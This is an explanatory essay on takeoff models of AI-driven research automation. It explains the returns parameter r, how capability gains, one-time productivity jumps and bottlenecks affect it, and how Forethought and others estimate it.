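# Whether AI Capability Gains Can Raise the Returns to AI Research in Takeoff Models

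## The returns parameter and what it decides

A takeoff model is a set of equations that projects how fast artificial intelligence improves during takeoff, the period after AI systems begin doing much of the research behind their own improvement. The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who reasoned in 1965 that because designing machines is an intellectual task, a machine that surpassed people at every such task could design a better machine, which could design a better one again. Good called the outcome an intelligence explosion. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, follows the idea from Good through later attempts to write it as mathematics. Many recent attempts borrow equations that economists wrote to explain technological growth, and their forecasts depend heavily on a number called the returns parameter, r. Roughly, r is the number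 of times AI software doubles when the total research that has gone into it doubles.

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a paper from the research group Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson use "software" to mean nearly everything in an AI system apart from the hardware: the structure of the network, the training algorithm, the methods for getting good data, the fine-tuning, the prompts, and the scaffolding that lets a model use tools. Researchers usually measure the level of software by how little compute (processing work) a system needs to reach a given performance. Eth and Davidson cite OpenAI's finding that the compute needed to train an image-recognition system to a fixed standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, which means that the level of training software doubled about every 16 months.

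New systems also do things that old ones could not do at all, so not every improvement takes that form. Eth and Davidson put such gains on the same scale by counting a gain in capability as one doubling if it adds as much research output as running twice as many copies would. Karthik Tadepalli of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, objects to this conversion in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). He points out that a single scale implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Ord adds that a model which tracks only efficiency describes an explosion of labour, not of intelligence, and may be something of a lower bound.

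The feedback loop arises because AI software can do the work that improves AI software. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) explain that better AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, which then produces better AI systems. Other technologies have similar loops (faster chips run better chip-design tools), but people still do much of the work in between. In AI research, the human part is shrinking. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that the share of its research and development work that AI completes under only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. They also estimate that, once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs, one leading developer's compute could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands of people such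 companies now employ.

Chips could also be part of the feedback loop, but new chips require factories and take years to produce, whereas a developer can deploy improved software almost immediately. Many takeoff models therefore hold compute fixed and estimate the effect of software improvements alone.

### The law of motion

The usual starting point is an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995. It belongs to what economists call a semi-endogenous growth model, one in which research produces progress but each further gain needs more research than the last. For AI software it reads:

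growth rate of S = a × R^λ × S^(−β)

S is the level of software and R is the research input. The growth rate is the percentage increase per year, not the absolute increase.

A large, draughty house with a fixed monthly ration of fuel can illustrate the symbols. Its residents look for ways to keep more rooms warm on the same ration, and each resident needs one warm room. S is the number of rooms that a unit of fuel keeps warm, R is the amount of searching, and the constant a reflects how handy the residents are. The constant sets the overall pace of progress but does not affect whether progress speeds up or slows down.

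The parallel-work exponent, λ (lambda), measures how much faster research progresses when more researchers work at the same time. At λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. At λ = 0.6, the value that Davidson and Houlden adopt in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast. Part of the loss comes from duplicated work, and part from work that has to happen in sequence, which Davidson and Houlden illustrate with the saying that nine women can't make a baby in one month.

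Researchers find the easiest improvements first, and each later one takes more work for the same proportional gain. Idea difficulty, β (beta), measures how steeply the required work rises. At β = 0.5, once software has doubled, the same research effort yields proportional progress about 29% more slowly than before. AI research has already made some of its easy gains. Tadepalli's examples are removing duplicated text from training data and discovering that developers had been striking the wrong balance between model size and the amount of training data. Nobody can make either gain twice. A β of zero would mean that ideas never get harder to find, and a negative β would mean that each advance makes the next one easier, but these models assume that β is positive.

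The research input R depends on the supply of researchers. In Jones's account, that supply grows because the population grows, and with a fixed population the growth rate of technology dwindles. AI research can increase its own supply of researchers, because doubling software efficiency lets the same physical compute run twice as many AI researchers. The number a developer can run is determined by effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by software efficiency. Tadepalli makes the comparison with Jones directly, and treats efficiency gains as population growth for automated researchers.

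The feedback elasticity, ε (epsilon), is the percentage rise in effective research input that follows from a 1% improvement in software. In the house it equals one. In AI it could be lower, if research also depends on experiments that better software does not make cheaper, or higher, if better software makes each AI researcher more able as well as cheaper to run. Research input then varies as S^ε, and substituting this into the law of motion leaves software as the only moving part:

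growth rate of S = constant × S^(λε − β)

If the exponent is positive, every improvement in software raises the growth rate, and if it is negative every improvement lowers it. The exponent is positive when λε is larger than β. Dividing one by the other gives the returns parameter:

r = λε / β

So progress accelerates when r exceeds one. (With β at zero or below, it accelerates for any positive λ and ε, and the ratio stops being informative.)

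### Why one is the threshold

Eth and Davidson at Forethought illustrate this with a simple example. One AI writes one research paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, after which the same chips can run two AIs. Suppose the next doubling takes six papers and the one after it eighteen. The three doublings then last 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If the second doubling instead takes three papers and the third four and a half, the doublings last 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and progress accelerates. Ideas get harder to find in both cases. The outcome depends on whether the number of papers needed for each doubling grows by more or less than a factor of two, because the AI workforce doubles each time.

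In general, after software doubles, keeping up the old growth rate takes 2^(β/λ) times as much research as before, and the doubling supplies 2^ε times as much. When r is above one, the doubling supplies more research than this requires. The table below shows the results for λ = 0.6 and ε = 1, with a first doubling of 100 days in every row and β chosen to give three values of r.

| r | Research needed to hold the pace after a doubling | Research supplied by a doubling | 2nd doubling | 5th doubling | 10th doubling | All ten |
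|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.4 times | 2 times | 111 days | 152 days | 255 days | 1,669 days |
| 1.0 | 2 times | 2 times | 100 days | 100 days | 100 days | 1,000 days |
| 1.2 | 1.8 times | 2 times | 93 days | 76 days | 54 days | 747 days |

All three rows end with software about a thousand times better than at the start, but the gap in doubling times compounds along the way. The second doubling takes only 18 days longer at r = 0.8 than at r = 1.2, while the twentieth takes 721 days at r = 0.8 and 27 days at r = 1.2.

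Eth and Davidson call the kind of acceleration in the bottom row a software intelligence explosion if it sustains itself with compute fixed. Tadepalli's formal version requires the growth rate to keep rising as software improves while compute and human labour stay constant, which excludes a temporary speed-up.

Taken literally, the bottom row implies that capability becomes infinite within about 1,500 days, because the doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings fit into that period. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen. He treats such equations as good descriptions over a finite period, just as exponential growth describes the early spread of an animal population but fails once the habitat fills up. One reason the equations would eventually fail is that there is presumably a limit to how efficient software can become. Another, which Ord thinks modellers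 have neglected, is that it takes time to find an improvement, build it into a new system and set that system to work. If each round of this process takes at least some fixed time, capability can still grow very steeply, even faster than any exponential, but it cannot reach infinity by any date.

The value of r determines whether progress speeds up or slows down, but the other quantities determine how abruptly it does so. Halving both λε and β in the bottom row keeps r at 1.2, but each doubling then takes 97% as long as the last instead of 93%. How fast software improves also depends on the starting pace. Eth and Davidson consider a case with r = 0.7, a first doubling of one month and no loss from parallel work. Progress slows from the outset, but software still improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year.

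An r above one does not guarantee an explosion either, because the derivation assumes that AI does all of the research and that research labour is the only input. Tadepalli drops the assumption of full automation and finds that the share of research tasks that only humans can do must also shrink fast enough, or those tasks become a bottleneck. Chan and colleagues add limits on compute and data, as well as processes that take time, such as training runs of three months or more. A lower ε can represent some of these constraints, but others need their own equations.

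### Other quantities called r

Definitions of r differ slightly between authors. *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, from the research institute Epoch AI, defines r as λ/β. It has no ε because it treats research effort as compute times efficiency, which makes ε equal to one. Epoch AI warns that this overstates the case for an explosion if progress also needs experiments and the compute they need does not fall as software improves. Davidson and Houlden at Forethought account for those experiments by making research input depend partly on AI labour and partly on a fixed stock of compute for experiments. They define r as λα/β, where α (alpha) is the weight on labour. Since only the labour part grows with software, α plays the same role as ε.

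The choice of definition makes a large difference to the value of r. Davidson and Houlden's central values are λ = 0.6, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, which give an r of 1.2. Epoch AI's formula omits α, so the same λ and β give 2.4. Ord's r is the power to which software is raised in the equation for its absolute rate of change, or 1 + λ − β, which is 1.35 with these values. It crosses one at the same point as Epoch AI's r, but the two are not comparable elsewhere. Tadepalli's "efficiency returns" have the same form as λε/β under another letter. Below, r always means λε/β.

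If software is measured by the research labour it can supply, ε equals one, and r is also the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input. This makes it possible to estimate r from the work of human researchers, before AI has taken over any of that work. Published central estimates run from about 0.8 to 4.

### Whether r stays put

Every exponent in the derivation is constant. At r = 1.2, progress accelerates even though r stays the same, so acceleration alone is not evidence that returns have improved. In reality, the exponents may not be constant. Eth and Davidson argue that r must eventually reach zero, because at the physical limits of a given stock of hardware, more research can't produce further progress. Their argument doesn't establish how r changes before then.

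One reason to think the returns parameter might rise as AI improves comes from biology. Stuart Kauffman, a theoretical biologist, gave the name "adjacent possible" to the set of things reachable in one step from what already exists. According to NMSR (2002), a science group's report of one of his talks, he introduced the idea by starting with a stock of molecules and the reactions between them, and asking which molecules could exist next. Each new molecule can take part in reactions that were not available before, so the set of possible next steps changes as new molecules form. Kauffman applied the idea to whole biospheres, and suggested in Edge's *The Adjacent Possible* that they may explore the adjacent possible about as fast as they can without destroying their own organisation. Athabasca University's *The Adjacent Possible*, a short note on his work, applies the same idea to technology,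 where each development opens up possibilities for the next.

The law of motion has no separate term for this. Its β captures only the net effect of easy ideas being used up and new ones arriving, and a constant β assumes that the balance between them never changes. More capable AI might change that balance, or it might change λ or ε instead. The question is therefore whether r changes as AI improves, and in which direction. Even a modest change is enough to matter, because in the model progress fizzles out when r is 0.9 and accelerates when r is 1.1.

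## Three ways the parameter could rise, and how a one-time gain differs

In a model, r can change only if the exponents can change. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) allows for this by treating each exponent as a local elasticity, which is the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another, at the current level of software and with all other inputs unchanged. An elasticity can therefore have a different value once software has improved a thousandfold.

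The law of motion still works over small steps, and progress still speeds up when λε exceeds β, but this condition now applies only at the current level of software. As long as β is positive, r can rise only if β falls, ε rises or λ rises.

When λ = 0.6, ε = 1 and β = 0.75, r is 0.8. The table below shows how changing any one of these exponents alone can raise r to 1.2.

| Change | What it means | r | λε − β | Each doubling, compared with the last |
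|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.8 | −0.15 | 11% longer |
| β falls to 0.5 | Ideas get harder to find more slowly | 1.2 | 0.10 | 7% shorter |
| ε rises to 1.5 | Doubling software supplies 2.8 times as much research, up from 2 times | 1.2 | 0.15 | 10% shorter |
| λ rises to 0.9 | Doubling research makes progress 1.9 times as fast, up from 1.5 times | 1.2 | 0.15 | 10% shorter |

β falls if advances start to open up new ideas faster, relative to the rate at which they use up easy ones. In the draughty house, sealing the gaps makes it worth installing ventilation that recovers heat, which would achieve little in a leaky building.

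ε rises if each improvement in software adds proportionally more to research than earlier improvements did. Chan and colleagues assume for simplicity that research input grows in proportion to software, but they share Tadepalli's doubt that numbers can replace talent. If the doubt is right, gains in capability would add more than the assumption implies. Automation also raises ε. Cunningham and colleagues observe that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, when language models could do almost none of the work. But a rise of this kind ends once AI does all the research, so it can't lift r any further after full automation.

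λ rises if additional researchers duplicate each other less, or if less of the work has to happen in sequence. Most models assume that λ can't exceed one. From a starting point of 0.6, this channel could therefore raise r by at most two-thirds, from 0.8 to about 1.3. The equations set no such limit on what β or ε could do.

### A tenfold gain that leaves r alone

Suppose instead that a breakthrough makes every AI researcher ten times as productive. In the law of motion, the constant a becomes ten times as large and software improves ten times as fast, but λ, β, ε and r keep their values. The residents of the house have bought a thermal camera. They find leaks ten times as fast, and the remaining leaks still get harder to find at the same rate as before. (Ten times as many researchers would achieve less, about a fourfold speed-up at λ = 0.6, and would also leave the exponents alone.)

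Ord describes a speed-up of this kind as running the same curve on a faster clock, so that a decade of human-only progress happens every year. The table compares this speed-up with a fall in β. Each column starts at the moment of the change, when software was on course to double in 100 days.

| Doubling | No change (r = 0.8) | Tenfold productivity (r = 0.8) | β falls to 0.5 (r = 1.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
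| 1st | 100 days | 10 days | 92 days |
| 2nd | 111 days | 11 days | 86 days |
| 5th | 152 days | 15 days | 69 days |
| 10th | 255 days | 25 days | 49 days |
| 15th | 429 days | 43 days | 35 days |
| 20th | 721 days | 72 days | 25 days |

With the one-time gain, progress slows to its old pace after about 22 doublings, but by then software has made about 22 years of progress in a little over two. The fall in β starts slowly, and software on that path overtakes the one-time gain only after about three years, when it is about 30 million times better than at the start. If software has a ceiling below that level, the path with the higher r never gets ahead. So a one-time gain can matter more than a change in r over any period a forecaster cares about, although it can't turn slowing progress into self-sustaining acceleration.

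The two cases look different in a time series if the breakthrough arrives all at once. On a log-log plot of software's growth rate against its level, the points fall on a line with slope λε − β. A tenfold productivity gain shifts the line up but leaves its slope at −0.15. A fall in β raises the slope to 0.10 without causing a jump in the growth rate.

Breakthroughs take time to spread. Suppose the tenfold gain reaches research teams evenly over five doublings of software. The growth rate then rises by about 43% per doubling, and the fitted slope is 0.51. An economist who knew that λε was 0.6 and assumed that a was constant would conclude that β was 0.09 and r was 7, even though the true value of r was 0.8 throughout.

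More research input from outside the loop can mislead in the same way. Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, points out that AI progress can speed up in calendar time even as each comparable improvement takes more work, because more contributors and better ways of sharing results increase the amount of work applied. A growth rate that rises for this reason does not show whether ideas have become easier to find.

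Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar conclusion from a model with a delay between each improvement and its effect on research. His ratio of feedback strength to the rate at which research gets harder plays the same role as r here. (His own r is the baseline productivity of research, which corresponds to a.) Raising baseline productivity speeds up progress without changing the ratio. He concludes that rapid progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence that AI improvement is amplifying itself, since a system that has just crossed the threshold can look like one that is only speeding up. In one of his simulations, which he presents as an illustration and not a forecast, the feedback never crosses the threshold but still brings artificial general intelligence forward from 24 years away to about 21.

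Some breakthroughs could both produce a one-time gain and raise r. Burtsev's model includes a frontier, the most that the current research paradigm can achieve, and research gets harder as AI approaches it. Suppose AI is halfway to the frontier when a new paradigm doubles the frontier's distance from the starting point. With his reference values, progress immediately becomes 2.25 times as fast, and his counterpart of β falls by two-thirds. The speedup is a one-time gain, while the fall in β raises r until AI nears the new frontier.

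One-time gains can also change r if they recur. Suppose better software reliably leads to a tenfold gain in research productivity once every ten doublings. Averaged over many doublings, these gains offset 0.33 of the original β of 0.75, so the effective β is about 0.42 and r is about 1.4. This change in r depends on software improvements continuing to produce such gains, rather than a single gain happening to arrive once.

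### When β is close to zero

If β falls far enough, r stops being a useful measure of returns. In the table, λε stays at 0.6 while β falls below zero.

| β | r | λε − β | Each doubling, as a share of the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.3 | 2 | 0.30 | 81.2% |
| 0.1 | 6 | 0.50 | 70.7% |
| 0.01 | 60 | 0.59 | 66.4% |
| 0 | undefined | 0.60 | 66.0% |
| −0.1 | −6 | 0.70 | 61.6% |

Between the third and fourth rows, r grows tenfold, but doubling times shorten only slightly faster. At β = 0, r is undefined. When β is negative, meaning ideas get easier to find, r is negative even though progress accelerates more strongly than at any positive β in the table. The difference, λε − β, rises smoothly and remains meaningful throughout.

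The problem affects estimates of r well before β reaches zero. If λε is 0.6 and β could be anywhere between zero and 0.2, then r could be anywhere from 3 to infinity, and an average over that range is meaningless. The difference λε − β ranges only from 0.4 to 0.6, so the practical uncertainty is modest. The problem matters most for the idea that advances open up further ideas, because a strong version of that effect would push β towards zero or below it.

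The difference also reflects how abruptly progress accelerates, which r alone does not. Chan and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 in an example. Both are averages of published estimates, though this λ is above the usual limit of one. With ε equal to one, r is about 1.4 and each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. From an initial doubling time of 4.5 months, the pace of progress rises tenfold in about 17 months. A λ of 0.6 and a β of 0.43 also give an r of 1.4, but each doubling then takes 89% as long as the last.

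The difference λε − β also has a drawback, because its size depends on the scale used to measure software. If researchers measured software by the square of its efficiency, λε − β would halve and r would stay the same. When β is positive, either quantity shows which side of the threshold AI is on. The difference also shows this when β is zero or negative, provided that everyone measures software in the same way.

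### Adding up the feedback loops

Cunningham and colleagues avoid the problem at β = 0 by adding feedback effects together. They draw AI development as a diagram of arrows, each with an elasticity, and multiply the elasticities around each loop to get that loop's strength. The sum over all loops is the total elasticity, which is the percentage by which software's absolute yearly improvement rises when its level rises by 1%. Software's growth rate increases over time when this total exceeds one.

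With compute fixed, their baseline model has two loops. Existing software directly affects its own further improvement, with a strength of 1 − β. It also makes AI more capable, which adds to research and so improves software, with a strength of λε. They call this the core feedback loop. In the example with β = 0.75, the two strengths add up to 0.25 + 0.6 = 0.85, so progress slows. When β falls to 0.5, the total rises to 1.1. The table translates their symbols. A is software, Ȧ is its absolute rate of improvement, R is research effort and C is AI capability.

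| Cunningham and colleagues | Meaning | Symbols used here |
|---|---|---|
| ε(Ȧ,A) | Direct effect of existing software on further improvement | 1 − β |
| ε(Ȧ,R) | Effect of research effort on improvement | λ |
| ε(C,A) × ε(R,C) | Effect of software on capability, times the effect of capability on research | ε |
| Total elasticity | Sum of both loops | 1 + λε − β |
| ε(Ȧ,R) / (1 − ε(Ȧ,A)) | Return to research | λ/β |

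Multiplying the return to research by ε gives the ratio r. Cunningham and colleagues use r when they look at data, and note that it requires β to be positive.

Splitting ε into two links, one from software to capability and one from capability to research, shows where each bottleneck would act. A shortage of data or training compute weakens the first link, while a shortage of human judgement or experimental compute weakens the second. On the paper's rough calibration, the core loop is still too weak for self-sustaining acceleration, though it appears to be getting stronger.

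A model with one kind of software can also leave out links between different kinds. Cunningham and colleagues extend their model to separate software that makes training more efficient from software that makes trained models cheaper to run. Suppose each kind has a total elasticity of 0.8 with respect to itself, so neither could accelerate alone. If a 1% gain in either also raises the absolute improvement of the other by 0.3%, then a 1% gain in both raises the absolute improvement of each by 1.1%, and they accelerate together. An estimate of r for training efficiency alone could therefore be below one even when AI software as a whole was above the threshold.

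Faster software progress doesn't guarantee faster progress in everything AI can do. In the model, narrow capabilities help improve algorithms, while broad ones matter to the wider economy. Software progress could keep accelerating through narrow capabilities while each improvement did less and less for broad ones. The model includes this effect as a superelasticity, the percentage change in an elasticity that follows from a 1% change in the level of software. Broad capabilities accelerate only if the total elasticity plus the superelasticity exceeds one.

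Suppose the total elasticity is 1.1 and the superelasticity is −0.3. Each doubling of software then raises the growth rate of software by 7% but lowers the growth rate of broad capabilities by 13%. Cunningham and colleagues guess that the superelasticity of overall capability is close to zero, because capability has risen steadily with the logarithm of training compute across many orders of magnitude. Their inference assumes that better algorithms help as much as extra compute does at every scale. They cite evidence against this assumption, since algorithmic progress so far has helped large training runs more than small ones.

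While β is positive, a 1% improvement in software changes r by a percentage equal to the superelasticity of λ plus that of ε, minus that of β. If the exponents are constant, all three superelasticities are zero and r does not change. A rise in ε can also leave r unchanged if β rises by the same percentage.

### Growth spurts

A rise in r above one may not last. Cunningham and colleagues give a simple case in which AI development depends on two algorithms and AI can improve only one of them. If each algorithm initially uses half of the compute in a training process, a tenfold improvement in the one AI can improve cuts the total from 100 units to 55, so overall efficiency rises 1.8-fold. Another tenfold improvement cuts the total only to 50.5. However good that algorithm becomes, overall efficiency can't double, because the other algorithm still uses 50 units.

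In this example, the elasticity of overall efficiency with respect to the second algorithm equals that algorithm's share of the cost. That share falls from 50% to 9% and then to 1%. Early on, the feedback can be strong enough for software to accelerate, and r measured at that stage would be above one. As the share shrinks, the feedback weakens and acceleration stops. Cunningham and colleagues call this temporary acceleration a growth spurt. Acceleration can resume if AI starts improving the other algorithm too.

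A low ceiling has the same effect. Chips run AI calculations through small programs called kernels, and if these already reach 50% of their possible efficiency, research can at most double it. Other algorithms have already become orders of magnitude more efficient and may improve much further. The authors expect AI to help most where it can check results with few resources, such as in making models faster to run, and less in designing new architectures, where tests require more. AI may also exhaust the easy improvements within a single area, as in an "apple-picking" model of research that Cunningham developed separately. An early rise in r could therefore come from the tasks that suit AI best, and end when those tasks stop limiting progress.

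Sunehag describes a similar pattern for research methods. A new method develops slowly, produces rapid gains as its use spreads, and then yields less as researchers use up its opportunities. Another method can then start a new acceleration. A series of these spurts could keep progress fast for a long time, even if r fell below one between them.

This limits what a measurement of r can establish. Ord shows that without strong assumptions about how the growth rate depends on software, returns over a finite range can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, because faster growth at later levels can make up for weak growth earlier. He treats a high elasticity as limited evidence for an explosion and suggests also tracking how the elasticity has been changing. An r of 1.2 that has been falling with every doubling suggests a spurt that will soon end, while an r of 0.9 that has been rising could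 cross the threshold within a few doublings.

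## How takeoff models set the parameter

Tom Davidson has worked on several takeoff models since 2023, first at the funder Open Philanthropy and then at Forethought. In all of them, research gets harder as software improves, while r is constant in some and falls in others. More capable AI can strengthen the feedback in these models only by automating more of the work or through a fixed conversion factor.

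### The compute-centric model

Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) estimates how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by what people earned from them in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. The simplest version of its model has no r. Effective compute grows because developers spend more, chips get cheaper and software improves, and its growth rate is the sum of those three rates. In one of Davidson's examples, spending grows at 30% a year and the other two at 40% each, so crossing a millionfold gap in effective compute takes about 13 years.

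According to *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the full version has three production functions (equations that relate inputs to output), for goods and services, hardware research and software research. Each takes in capital, labour, effective compute and a level of automation. Research improves hardware and software, which increases the effective compute available at the next step.

Davidson's estimates of r for hardware are higher than most estimates for software. Eth and Davidson report them as about 7 for computing hardware historically and about 5 for graphics processors, the chips that run most AI, between 2006 and 2022, though they suspect both figures are somewhat too high. At an r of 5, doubling cumulative research spending halves the cost of computing five times, to about 3% of what it was.

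For software, the blog Astral Codex Ten quotes a rough calculation by Davidson. If 20,000 good researchers double software every two years, a doubling takes 40,000 researcher-years. He assumes that diminishing returns will have raised this about a hundredfold, to 4 million, by the time AI can do all cognitive tasks. But a developer could then run about 100 million AI researchers, who could finish the first doubling within about a month. Even if r stays at one, each doubling takes twice as much research as the last, so the hundredfold rise does not mean that r has fallen.

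However, bottlenecks can change r as the model runs. The parameter ρ (rho) sets how easily one research input can replace another. Davidson uses −0.5, a value from the economic settings he considers most similar. In a simplified case, research has two inputs, AI labour and everything else, and 1% more AI labour initially adds 0.5% to total research input. That 0.5 is the feedback elasticity, ε. The table shows how ε changes as AI labour grows while the other input stays fixed, with λ at 0.6 and β at 0.25.

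| ρ | ε at first | ε after 10 times the AI labour | ε after 100 times | r at first | r after 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.91 | 1.2 | 2.2 |

When ρ is −0.5, the inputs that AI researchers can't replace eventually hold them back, and r falls well below one even though ideas get harder to find at the same rate as before. A positive ρ would mean that abundant AI labour can increasingly replace the other input, for instance by reasoning out results that would otherwise take an experiment. That would raise r even after full automation, but to at most 2.4 in this example, because ε can't exceed one.

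In the 2023 model, automation raises ε because each task that AI takes over gives AI labour more weight in research. The feedback can therefore strengthen while AI is still taking over tasks and weaken once the remaining inputs become scarce. Each simulation separately draws a value for the penalty on parallel work, and better AI does not change that value.

### A constant r with a distant limit

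Eth and Davidson (March 2025) use a simpler model that covers only software and hold r constant, partly for theoretical reasons. Each idea improves software by some proportion. If a field contains many independent problems whose difficulty varies over several orders of magnitude, each doubling of work should solve about the same number of them.

Eth and Davidson also point to experience curves, the tendency of a product's cost to fall by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. This pattern has held for decades for transistors and solar panels. But the curves track production, and economists often attribute them to practice on the job, so they are indirect evidence about research. Eth and Davidson acknowledge this, and consider the constant form one of the more likely sources of a mistake that would overturn their analysis.

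Their best guess for r today is between 1 and 4. They lower it to between 0.5 and 2 when compute is fixed, because growing compute may have driven many of the software gains credited to researchers. They don't specify the path r takes as it eventually falls to zero, but they infer that early automation makes an explosion more likely, since r will have had less time to fall.

In discussing compute, Eth and Davidson describe several ways capable AI could hold r up. AI researchers might remove bugs before an experiment runs, stop it as soon as the result is clear, and extrapolate from smaller runs, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. AI might even move to a new paradigm that needs little or no training. In the notation used here, these would all raise ε by making research depend less on compute. Eth and Davidson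 account for them in choosing the range of 0.5 to 2, but none of their equations makes r depend on how capable the AI researchers are.

### From 1.4 to 1.2

In August 2025, Davidson and Houlden at Forethought narrowed this to a central estimate of 1.2. They started from Epoch AI's figure for image recognition, where training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of research input, and made five adjustments to it.

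| Step | Change | r |
|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | | 1.4 |
| Better software makes AI smarter as well as cheaper | × 2 | 2.8 |
| Improvements made after training, such as fine-tuning and scaffolding | × 1.45 | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | cut by a quarter | 3 |
| Researchers can't move to larger hardware | × 9/16 | 1.7 |
| Returns steepen before full automation | − 0.5 | 1.2 |

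The first adjustment bears most directly on whether capability raises returns. When training efficiency doubles, a developer can train a model that would previously have taken twice the compute, and run it with about 30% less compute than such a model used to need. Davidson and Houlden ask how many doublings of the number of AI copies would be equally useful. Small machine-learning experiments suggest about 1.7, and studies of human productivity suggest about 2.5. Davidson and Houlden put more weight on the experiments and settle on 2.

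The estimate treats this factor as constant, so a doubling of training efficiency is worth two doublings of the workforce whether the AI is mediocre or better than any human researcher. If a doubling became worth three, with everything else unchanged, r would be 1.8. If extra intelligence stopped helping and a doubling was worth only one, r would be 0.6. Davidson and Houlden's central case for acceleration therefore depends on a number that could change as AI improves, and the evidence for that number comes from small models and from people.

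They also estimate r without capability gains, counting only improvements that make AI cheaper to run. They get about 1 to 2 and conclude that r is still fairly likely to exceed 1. But this estimate leaves out the last three steps in the table, which together cut the main estimate from 4 to 1.2. Cutting the efficiency-only estimate in the same proportion would bring it down to between 0.3 and 0.6.

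Davidson and Houlden convert gains in thinking speed in a similar way. In their equations, a researcher who thinks twice as fast avoids the losses from parallel work, so with λ at 0.6, doubling everyone's speed has the same effect as running about 3.2 times as many copies. The model treats this gain as extra doublings of software and leaves λ unchanged. If AI progress shifted towards faster thinking, r would rise even if researchers worked no better in parallel.

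#### The downward adjustments

The model's own equation could justify a larger cut than the one from 4 to 3. It gives AI labour and experimental compute equal weight, so if both had been growing at the same rate, freezing compute would halve r. Davidson and Houlden defend the smaller cut by arguing that the most important experiments use about as much compute as the largest training runs. Those runs have grown along with the supply of compute, so developers can't do more such experiments than before, and the growth in compute may have helped less than it appears.

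Davidson and Houlden next reduce r from 3 to 1.7 to exclude gains that came from larger hardware. Each time researchers got more compute, they could look for algorithms that only work at the new scale, where nobody had yet found the easy improvements. With hardware fixed, that supply of new ideas stops. To estimate the size of this effect, Davidson and Houlden compare two measurements of training efficiency on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Epoch AI found that efficiency doubled every 9 months, while OpenAI found a doubling time of 16 months for reaching a fixed level of performance. Davidson and Houlden therefore multiply r by 9/16.

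The two studies also cover different periods and use different methods, so scale may not explain the whole gap. Davidson and Houlden add that OpenAI's method does not quite hold hardware fixed either. The hardware needed to reach the fixed target shrinks over time, so progress at a truly constant scale might be slightly faster than the 16-month figure indicates.

This adjustment rests on the claim that new ideas have opened up during AI research. Davidson and Houlden attribute the new ideas to hardware, so they remove the effect of those ideas from an estimate that holds hardware fixed. If software advances also opened up new ideas, the 1.4 would already include that effect at its historical strength, and there would be no way to separate it from the rest.

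The last adjustment lowers r from 1.7 to 1.2 because returns may start to diminish faster before AI can do all of the research. Returns diminish faster in most fields than they have in software, and software may come to resemble those fields. Davidson and Houlden assume that software is about ten orders of magnitude from its limit and that r falls in equal steps to zero over that distance, losing 0.17 with each tenfold improvement. They expect roughly three tenfold improvements by 2030. If there were five before AI took over the research, r would start at 0.85 and progress would slow from the outset.

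### The rule of falling r

Davidson and Houlden don't rely on the central estimate alone. Their simulations draw the starting value from a range between 0.4 and 3.6, three times lower and three times higher than 1.2, with equal weight on equal ratios. This gives about a 60% chance that r starts above one. After that, r follows a fixed rule:

r after the next doubling = r now − (starting r / number of doublings to the ceiling)

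The model lowers r by the same amount each time software doubles, with the amount chosen so that r reaches zero when software reaches the ceiling. After half the doublings, r is half its starting value. The table applies this rule to a ceiling 40 doublings away.

| Starting r | Lost at each doubling | r after 10 doublings | r after 20 | r after 30 | Drops below one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | Below one from the start |
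| 1.2 | 0.03 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | After about 7 doublings |
| 3.6 | 0.09 | 2.7 | 1.8 | 0.9 | After about 29 doublings |

Under this rule, software stops accelerating once it has covered 1 − 1/r of the distance to the ceiling, where r is the starting value. That fraction is only a sixth for a starting r of 1.2, but nearly three-quarters for 3.6. A higher starting r makes software accelerate more strongly and for longer, although r also falls by more with each doubling.

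The length of each doubling follows from r at that point:

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

Here p is λε. Davidson and Houlden set it at about 0.3 in their central case and keep it constant within each run, so better AI never raises λ or ε. Since r is p divided by β, r falls only because β rises. β starts at 0.25 when r is 1.2, reaches 0.5 halfway to the ceiling, and grows without limit as software approaches the ceiling. The rule is therefore an assumption that ideas get harder to find at an ever steeper rate.

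The distance to the ceiling is the least certain part. Davidson and Houlden estimate that a person's lifetime of learning takes about 10^24 calculations, and suppose that the first AI to automate AI research takes 10^28 calculations to train. Matching the efficiency of human learning would then be a 10,000-fold improvement, which they widen to a range of 100-fold to a million-fold. AI could probably learn even more efficiently than humans, because the brain has far more connections than a lifetime of experience can train well, and even experts spend only a small part of their lives studying their own field. Adding these gains brings the total to 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, though this estimate involves a good deal of guesswork.

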